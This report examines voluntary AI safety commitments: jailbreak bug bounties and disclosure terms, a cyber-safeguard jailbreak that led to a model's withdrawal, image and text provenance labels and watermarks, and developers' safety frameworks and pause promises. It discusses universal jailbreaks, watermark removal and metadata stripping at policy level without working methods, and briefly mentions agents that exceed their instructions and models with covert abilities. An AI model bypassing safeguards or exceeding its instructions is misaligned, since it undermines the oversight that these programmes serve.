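In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It withstood attack for five days, but then four entrants got through all eight questions, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. The company judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, so assessing them still required judgement despite the fixed list of questions. Anthropic noted that the contest was easier than a real attack in one respect, because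 entrants could immediately see from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough.

This work pays poorly on average. If one person had won the full $15,000 in the earlier contest, the prize would have come to about $5 per hour of the participants' combined time. Many of them presumably took part for the challenge or for recognition, and recognition is harder to earn if the results must stay secret.

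A contest for universal jailbreaks also misses many problems. A method that gets answers to nine out of ten questions may earn only a small discretionary award, although an attacker who lacks a single piece of knowledge needs only one answer. The question lists have mostly covered biological and chemical weapons, so they leave out chatbots that encourage suicide or treat people unfairly, and agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker's involvement.

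### How the scope changed from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI (2023) announced its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. It covered security flaws but excluded jailbreaks. According to TechTarget, OpenAI said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and asked people to report them through a separate form, without a reward.

That October, Google (2023) extended its existing bounty to AI, describing this as a way to carry out its White House commitments. It would pay for hidden instructions that changed a victim's account, leaks of sensitive training data and theft of a confidential model's weights, but not for making a chatbot produce harmful content in the user's own session. This distinction works well for account security, where the victim is another user, but badly for weapons, whose potential victims are not using the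 chatbot.

Anthropic went further in August 2024, offering up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output, though Anthropic said it had already been running an invitation-only programme. Like Google, Anthropic linked its announcement to the White House pledge. Few other practices have such direct statements linking them to the pledge, although a company has an obvious interest in showing that it keeps its promises.

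Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a higher reward of $25,000 and an invitation for researchers to attack the classifiers the company was preparing for more dangerous models. The contest ran until 18 May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections of this kind on 22 May, which would have left little time to repair a serious weakness found near the end of the contest. It moved the participants to a new programme for Opus 4 the same day.

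OpenAI had meanwhile begun to run private contests for jailbreaks in biology. In March 2026 it also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which covers faults such as the hijacking of AI agents and evasion of account bans but still excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said it might reward other flaws case by case if they led directly to harm and had "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Three years after its first bounty, the company was paying for many more kinds of fault but still preferred those it could fix individually.

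### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI set out the terms of its biology bounty in *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and an announcement on 9 July 2026.

| | September 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | GPT-5.6, with GPT-5.5 until 27 July |
| Questions | Ten | Five | Number not announced |
| Top reward | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
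| Applications | Three weeks | Two months | Continuous |

OpenAI invites biology red-teamers it already trusts to its bug bounty and considers applications from others. In 2025 applicants had to give their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. To earn the full reward, they must find one prompt that, starting from an empty chat, gets the model to answer every question without triggering OpenAI's moderation.

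Cutting the list from ten questions to five may have made the task easier. If a prompt had a 90% chance of succeeding on each question, independently of the others, it would succeed on all ten in one run about 35% of the time and on all five about 59% of the time. But OpenAI has not published either list, and the five questions may be harder. In 2025 it also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts. The April 2026 terms include only discretionary awards for partial success.

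In July OpenAI turned the contest into a continuing private programme. This is an improvement because researchers can now look for new jailbreaks after a launch, not just during a set period. But none of the three announcements states how many people took part, how many hours they spent or whether anyone won. The higher reward could mean that nobody had succeeded, that too few experts had applied or that OpenAI had become more worried about the risk.

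The contest also covers only biology, so it would not have paid an outsider for the universal jailbreak that British government testers found in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

OpenAI pays far more for conventional security flaws than for biology jailbreaks. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that in September 2026 researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian company, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI raised its security rewards to as much as $172,000, including bonuses. That is more than three times the top reward for a biology jailbreak. A high reward makes sense because a security flaw can expose customers' data immediately, but the difference gives researchers who can find both kinds of flaw a reason to spend their time on software.

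### What other developers pay for

The Future of Life Institute compared the bug bounties of nine developers in 2026. The table adds OpenAI's later changes and takes the scope of Meta's bounty from the company's own rules.

| Company | Model faults covered | Top reward for them | Who can enter | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $35,000 | Invited researchers | Findings confidential |
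| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks in biology; hijacked agents under a public bounty | $50,000 for jailbreaks | Vetted applicants for jailbreaks | Jailbreak findings confidential |
| Google | Security and abuse problems, such as harmful actions by an AI product | $20,000, adjusted for report quality | Almost anyone | Researcher chooses the date but should warn Google |
| Meta | Privacy and security faults, such as leaked training data | Unclear | Anyone who follows the rules | After Meta has had reasonable time to investigate |
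| xAI | None | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral | No public bounty found | None found | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Meta opened its AI features to bounty hunters in 2023 and clarified the rules a year later (Meta, *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024*, 2025). The rules cover "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models. A prompt that merely makes Meta AI give dangerous advice does not fit that description. The institute lists $30,000 as the maximum for Meta AI, but Meta gives that figure for a flaw in its Quest headset and lists no separate maximum for Meta AI.

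xAI has a security bounty that pays thousands of dollars for critical flaws but explicitly excludes model behaviour. The institute's failure to find a public bounty at the last four companies does not show that they ignore reports. Outsiders simply have no published offer to rely on. The EU's code of practice mentions bounties only as one example of how to monitor a model after release.

Organisations other than the developer sometimes pay researchers for finding vulnerabilities. 0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla launched in 2024, lists models from companies including Google, Meta, IBM and Cohere, and has a category for jailbreaks. It can therefore reward findings that a developer's own programme excludes, though Mozilla cannot require the developer to fix them.

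### Secrecy and legal protection

Anthropic's disclosure rules depend on what researchers find. Its public security bounty lets them eventually publish a flaw and report similar flaws to other companies. Its private jailbreak programme requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may reveal only that the programme exists and that they took part. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

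Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak, and a developer may need weeks to block it and may not be able to block it completely. A jailbreak scores lower on Anthropic's draft scale if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, since attackers are then less likely to obtain it.

These reasons support delaying the publication of results better than they support permanent silence. A company could say how many people took part and how many succeeded, as Anthropic did in 2025, without helping an attacker. Secrecy also harms other developers. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but a researcher bound by one company's agreement may be unable to warn the rest.

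People who look for jailbreaks outside a bounty risk lawsuits and account suspension, because developers' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards and monitoring software cannot easily distinguish researchers from attackers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Companies would also promise to protect these researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vet people for access and by offering a fair appeal.

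*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of faults, and a shared system for passing reports to every affected developer. These proposals would help with faults that no bounty covers and with jailbreaks that work on several models.

Some companies offer part of this protection. Meta states that its bounty terms authorise testing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which matters because liability under that law depends on whether a person had permission. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research under its security bounty, but reserves the right to decide what counts as good faith. It asks people to send jailbreaks to a separate email address, and the bounty's rules do not make clear whether the same promise covers those reports. In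 its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic says it will take all good-faith reports seriously and work with researchers on "timely and safe disclosure". None of these terms plainly guarantees that researchers who test a model's safeguards will keep their accounts.

### The jailbreak report that took Fable offline

Before it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ran an external bounty in which researchers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. The model came out on 9 June 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a narrower way to bypass the model's cyber safeguards.

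Amazon told Anthropic about the vulnerability, as it would have under ordinary coordinated disclosure. But *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. The Commerce Department imposed its export controls the next day, and by 10 p.m. that day Anthropic had withdrawn both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

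Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a commercial model, since probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It later reported that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the report. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, had seen the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it.

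Both sides were arguing about severity without an agreed scale, a problem that contests for universal jailbreaks had avoided. The jailbreak that kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks would not have won such a contest.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also began drafting the severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anthropic's announcements do not mention a reward for these reports, so the programme may be a reporting channel rather than a bounty.

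Anthropic thus invited more outside reports after one had done it serious harm, which is some evidence that the practice will last. But the episode doesn't directly test a bounty, because the report came from an investor's staff, the harm came through government action, and Anthropic needed to show officials that it took jailbreaks seriously. No developer appears to have disclosed a case in which a bounty finding delayed a release. Bounties also cost developers little, and confidentiality agreements spare them most of the embarrassment. If a company let a private bounty lapse, few outsiders would notice.

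The episode may have made future bounties riskier for the companies that run them. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, so it could now pay for a report that leads officials to restrict its own model. A company that stops asking for reports avoids that risk, but may not learn of a jailbreak until officials report it or someone uses it in an attack.

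## Labels that show where content came from

A provenance label, unlike a bug bounty, works only if several companies cooperate. Since 2023, companies have made more progress in marking images than in showing the labels to viewers.

### One image from generator to viewer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded street and posts it online. The image passes through six steps:

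1. OpenAI's software adds a watermark, a pattern of changes to the pixels that are too small to see.
2. The software writes a record of which tool made the image and when. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file that works like a fingerprint, and signs the record with a secret key. The signed record is the image's Content Credentials.
3. The user saves the image and may crop it, convert it or take a screenshot. A screenshot is a new file without the record, but it usually still contains the watermark.
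4. The user uploads the file. The platform often makes a smaller copy and may discard the record in the process.
5. The platform's software may look for the record, the watermark, both or neither.
6. If the software finds a signal, the platform decides whether to show a label, how to word it and where to put it.

### What a signature proves

Software checks Content Credentials by recalculating the hash and comparing it with the one in the record. It also uses a public key to confirm that the signature was made with the matching secret key. The check fails if someone has changed the picture or the record. Platforms must also know whose key it is, so C2PA, the industry group behind the standard, maintains a list of trusted signers. Google's *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* describes plans to check credentials against that list and show the results in image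 search.

A valid signature proves that a known company or device signed this record for this file, and that nobody has altered either since. It does not prove that the picture is truthful. Someone could photograph a fake on a screen with a camera that signs its pictures, and the signature would be valid. A genuine photograph of an old flood also keeps its valid signature when someone posts it as news.

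The signature may not show how much of a picture AI made, either. OpenAI warns that a signal from its tools means only that one of them probably processed the content. The user may have uploaded a real photograph and asked for a small change.

Content Credentials are tamperproof, as The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) calls them, only in the sense that software can detect changes to the record. Anyone can delete the whole record, so a missing record is weak evidence that an image is real. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no firm result when it finds no signal.

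### How watermarks differ from Content Credentials

The most widely used watermark is SynthID, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. An encoder embeds a pattern by changing the content slightly, and a matching decoder looks for that pattern. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), the decoder should still find it after someone has cropped, compressed, filtered or screenshotted the file.

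| | Content Credentials | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Record attached to the file | Pattern in the content itself |
| Information | Tool, date, signer and edits | A participating company's tool probably processed the content |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Usually detectable |
| After heavy cropping or compression | Often lost | Sometimes undetectable |
| Who can read it | Anyone with software for the open standard | Anyone with access to a company's detector |

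A watermark can identify an AI-generated image even when the image's metadata is gone. After the US senator Mitch McConnell went to hospital in June 2026, a fabricated image of him spread across several platforms as screenshots, which would have removed any metadata. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark survived and showed that the image was AI-generated. A determined forger may be able to remove the watermark, however. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, notes that people have built tools that they claim can remove SynthID.

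Access to the detector has widened slowly. Google first offered it to early testers and a waiting list of journalists and researchers (Google, *SynthID Detector*). In November 2025 it let anyone check an image through its Gemini app, and on 7 October 2026 it released the detector fully to the public, according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026). One argument for the earlier restrictions is that a forger with a detector can keep editing an image until the watermark disappears. But a watermark is of little use to the public if only Google can detect it.

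Detectors can also be wrong about real pictures. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. The denials are not conclusive, since someone else may have edited a picture without the poster's knowledge, but Google updated the detector after the investigation.

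Watermarking text is harder still. At each step, a language model assigns a likelihood to every possible next word or piece of a word. OpenAI's textGrain system prepares several adjusted sets of these likelihoods, which average out to the original ones, and uses a secret key to choose a set. The model picks its next word at random according to the likelihoods in that set. A detector with the same key checks whether the finished text fits the key's pattern more often than expected by chance. The method works poorly when the model has little choice of words, as in a short factual answer or a piece of code.

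OpenAI tested the standard watermark in the EU's 24 official languages, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. The detector detected 69.0% of watermarked texts in Spanish but only 42.2% in Romanian. If a university checked 1,000 Spanish essays, 100 of them watermarked, the detector would correctly flag 69 and wrongly flag nine, so about one in nine flags would be wrong. Stronger watermarks helped in the languages with lower detection rates.

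### Promises and adoption from 2023 to 2026

The White House pledge of July 2023 dealt with labelling content when it is generated. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, quotes its promise of "robust provenance, watermarking, or both, for AI-generated audio or visual content", which did not cover text. Google and Meta, which own both AI models and platforms, could keep this promise without labelling any image from another company's generator.

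At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord to work against deceptive AI-generated images, audio and video in that year's elections. TikTok, X and Snap, three platforms that had not joined the White House pledge, signed alongside developers such as OpenAI and Google. The signatories agreed to develop provenance tools and to try to detect deceptive election content on their services. The accord set no penalties and no target for how much content they should label.

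C2PA had grown from six founders to hundreds of members by October 2025, when The Washington Post reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft were on its steering committee. OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images in 2024 and also joined the committee. TikTok, already a member, joined the committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Twitter had been a member but left after Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X.

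SynthID began as Google's own watermarking system and had marked more than 20 billion items by November 2025, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. By then, Nvidia had become its first outside partner. OpenAI, the voice-generation company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao followed in May 2026, a rare case of leading rivals sharing one company's safety technology. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the watermark is a backup for when metadata does not survive.

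By late 2026 the main developers had reached these positions:

| Developer | Signals |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content Credentials and SynthID on images; SynthID on audio; text watermarks for ChatGPT users in the EU; Sora, its video generator, discontinued |
| Google | SynthID across its consumer AI products; Content Credentials on Gemini output |
| Meta | A standard metadata tag on Meta AI output; no Content Credentials found in March 2026 |
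| Apple | SynthID on Image Playground images and some AI-edited photos |
| Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Kakao | Partners in SynthID |

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index singled out Google for strong watermarking, but it used evidence only up to 3 June. OpenAI then extended SynthID to audio on 31 July and began watermarking text in the EU in October. Some older OpenAI models that the company plans to retire soon still do not add these signals to output sold through its developer service.

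Apple received no points for labelling in the study of the White House commitments, but an iPhone update now adds SynthID, a hidden watermark, to AI images (Chawake, 2026, *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images*). The update came shortly before the EU's marking duty reached existing systems, so it is weak evidence of a voluntary change. OpenAI's treatment of text is easier to interpret because the company watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, where the law requires it, and leaves the choice to business customers elsewhere. By contrast, it marks images and audio worldwide.

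### What the audits found

Companies' figures can make labelling look more complete than it is. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that users saw the "AI info" label on more than 360 million items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram during 29 days of October 2024. Meta did not give the total number of AI-generated items, so readers cannot calculate the share it labelled.

Three independent tests measured that share by posting material known to come from AI.

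| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 labelled, or 33% |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform disclosed it |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, posted across five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |

For its first audit, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, spent three weeks posting AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material made with their own generators, even on their own platforms.

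The Washington Post confirmed that a Sora video contained Content Credentials naming OpenAI, then posted it on eight platforms using their default settings. All eight removed the credentials, so viewers could not inspect them. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, and viewers had to open the description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content".

One video is a small sample, and some platforms had never promised to label it. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images.

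In its second audit, Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had made some progress, and that Google was attaching credentials more consistently. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 AI images.

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, examined the results and found that many failures came from incompatible formats. OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA standard, while Meta AI used a simpler metadata tag. LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised the signals from OpenAI and Meta but missed Google's, so both platforms scored 67%. Instagram appeared to check for the simpler tag and ignore C2PA records.

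IPTC recommended that generators add both kinds of metadata. Two months after the audit, OpenAI addressed part of the problem by having its tools certified as conforming to the C2PA standard, which should make its records easier for platforms to read.

The platforms gave little explanation. After the first audit, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record but did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. Google later told The Washington Post that adoption would take time, while LinkedIn and Pinterest would not comment to the newspaper on the record, and Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not reply to it.

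### The chain as a product

The chance that a viewer sees a label is the product of three rates. Suppose generators tag 90% of AI images, 80% of those tags survive until the platform checks the file, and the platform reads the tag and displays a label in 70% of the remaining cases. The share of images with a label is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

or about 50%. Each company could describe its own part as mostly working, yet half the images would have no label.

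Improving the weakest step helps most. Perfect display would raise the total to 72%, while perfect tagging would raise it only to 56%. Adding a watermark that lasts in nine out of ten cases where the metadata disappears would raise survival from 80% to 98% and the total to about 62%, but only if the platform looks for the watermark.

The weakest link in the audits was how platforms read and displayed the signals. The Washington Post's video had valid credentials when it reached the platforms, but seven of the eight showed nothing. In March, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, which shows that the whole process can work. If 90% of images were tagged and 80% of those tags survived in that audit too, Instagram's total of 14% would imply that it labelled only about 20% of the tagged images it received, while LinkedIn's total would imply about 93%. These are rough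 estimates, because the audits did not measure each step separately and some of the failures came from mismatched formats.

The audits probably tested an easier case than viewers usually face. The auditors used generators from large companies that had promised to mark their output, but someone trying to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no signal. Ordinary images also pass between more people. Mantzarlis found that saving an AI video on a laptop before posting it to another platform could strip the metadata, and so could cropping.

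Incomplete labelling can also mislead people about the images without labels. Suppose 20 of every 100 pictures in a feed come from AI and the platform labels half of them. A viewer who assumes that the 90 unlabelled pictures are all real will be wrong about ten of them, or 11%. At Instagram's labelling rate in the March audit, the figure would be about 18%, barely below the 20% with no labels at all.

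### Why joining was easier than labelling

Joining C2PA or adding metadata to a file takes a developer little money or effort, and gives it something to show governments that are asking for safeguards. A platform that displays the label has to support several formats, word the label and deal with complaints. Much of the benefit goes to viewers and to other companies whose content becomes easier to trust. Platforms therefore have less reason to display labels than developers have to join C2PA or add metadata.

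In May 2024, Meta began to put a "Made with AI" label on images whose metadata indicated AI use. Photographers objected because minor edits in Adobe Photoshop could trigger the label. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) notes that a photo could get the label even if AI had left 99% of it untouched. The metadata correctly recorded the use of an AI tool, but Meta's wording implied that AI had made the whole picture.

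Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reports that in September the company announced another change, meant to make the label seem less like a penalty for edited photographs. Meta kept labelling under criticism, which is some evidence that the practice is durable, but it made labelling easier to sustain by making the label vaguer. Few people looked for the missing detail. During the 29 days Meta reported, users acted on the label, for example by clicking it, in fewer than one in 10,000 views on either Facebook or Instagram.

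Platforms may also fear that labels reduce engagement. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, suggests that users may be less likely to share a labeled post. This is plausible, but it is a reporter's expectation rather than a measured effect. If it is right, a platform that labels carefully could lose some activity to one that does not.

Differences in costs between firms don't fully explain missing labels, because Google and Meta failed to label some output from their own tools. Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting fake images at the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its content decisions, similarly wrote in March 2026 that Meta must do more to help users tell real content from fake, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s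 optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*.

Companies have been more willing to add invisible signals than visible marks. In 2025 OpenAI put a visible mark on Sora videos but let subscribers to its "pro" plan download some without it. In August 2026 Google began letting users remove visible watermarks from AI content but kept its invisible watermark, SynthID (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). An invisible watermark doesn't spoil the customer's picture, but viewers learn where the picture came from only if they check for the watermark or the platform does it for them.

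Platforms have begun to do more since labelling laws took effect. In November 2026 X was testing automatic labels that show why its software flagged a post, partly so that creators can correct mistakes. On 2 December Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI images and videos whose creators fail to label them. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that the company admitted its systems would make errors and offered creators a review.

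Instagram's policy gives honest creators a reason to disclose their use of AI, because hiding it can now reduce their audience. It also moves much of the work of labelling from the platform to its users. People who want to deceive will not label their own fakes, so Instagram still has to detect them. In March it had labelled a smaller share of AI images than any other platform in the audit.

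## Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

A safety framework may require a developer to hold back a model it has already paid to train, whereas labeling images need not delay a product. The promise to pause is therefore potentially the most expensive voluntary commitment. Anthropic was the first company to make it, in September 2023, and withdrew it in February 2026.

### How a framework works

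Frameworks differ in their details, but most follow the same steps:

1. The company names a capability that could lead to severe harm.
2. It sets a threshold, which describes how capable a model must be before the danger becomes serious.
3. It tests its models to see whether any has reached the threshold.
4. If a model has reached it, or the company cannot rule this out, the company puts suitable safeguards in place before going on. Depending on the danger, that can mean before release, before its own staff use the model or before further training.

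The lower of the two weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a typical example. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous answers. They also include security controls that make the model's weights harder to steal, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

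In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. GPT-5.5 had fallen short of that level in April. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards than its earlier models.

Thresholds are hard to write for capabilities that nobody has yet seen. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic set the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the difference with an example. If developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the effective scale of AI grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress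 means fitting two such years into one, which gives a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic must also find it plausible that automated research caused much of the acceleration. Alternatively, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and has revised the definition twice since February 2026.

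### From one framework to twelve

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. The idea spread beyond these three developers at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China.

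Each signatory promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable without adequate safeguards and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. Sixteen companies had now made a version of Anthropic's promise to stop. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise without ever having to stop by setting them far above the risks of any model it expected to build.

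In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic with comparable frameworks by early 2026, which makes 12. At least four of the 16 original Seoul signatories must therefore have lacked one a year after their deadline. The frameworks had meanwhile served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

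### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic has revised its promise several times.

| Version | Promise to stop | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | Anthropic may loosen its limits in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
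| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise | Anthropic will delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | Same two situations |

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The executive summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

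Both versions had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund cite a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version's clause was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. From October 2024, therefore, Anthropic's promise to stop depended on what its competitors did, although few people outside the company seem to have read it that way.

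Anthropic also eased some of the policy's detailed requirements. After the first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. On 14 May 2025, it removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the attacks that its new "ASL-3" level of protection had to withstand. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 with that level of protection. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users with a jailbreak, not from stolen weights. That may be right, but a company that writes its own standard can relax it shortly before having to meet it.

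Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic had previously committed to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, but now only recommends it for the industry. Anthropic also stopped promising an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had dealt with the risks from a model able to do the work of a junior researcher. The policy no longer lists nuclear and radiological weapons among the dangers it covers.

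Several of Anthropic's commitments remain unconditional. The company will maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons. A senior staff member still oversees the policy, employees can report violations anonymously, and an outside party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, it covers all of the company's public models together, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the company argues that going ahead adds little danger because rivals pose the same risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs. When that argument plays a major role in the decision, the report also needs approval from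 the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 shows how detailed these documents can be. The chapter on misaligned models makes eight claims and gives evidence for each. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly. The chapter also sets out the argument's limitations and includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

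The second addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding. In February 2026, the company set a goal of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was specific enough for outsiders to ask whether Anthropic had met it, but the company made the comparison itself.

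The third addition is a set of commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
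- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here means a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. These conditions leave a large gap. If Anthropic and two competitors were within a few months of one another and one competitor had weak safeguards, neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not every competitor would be careful. That is probably the most dangerous kind of race, and it resembles the one in 2026. In the threshold model of keeping or dropping a practice, Anthropic has moved from promising to stop almost regardless of its rivals to promising to stop only when it has no close rival or when all of them are careful.

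### Changes after February 2026

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, published in April, clarified the threshold for AI research and added that the company remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. This addition changed nothing, since a company can always choose to pause.

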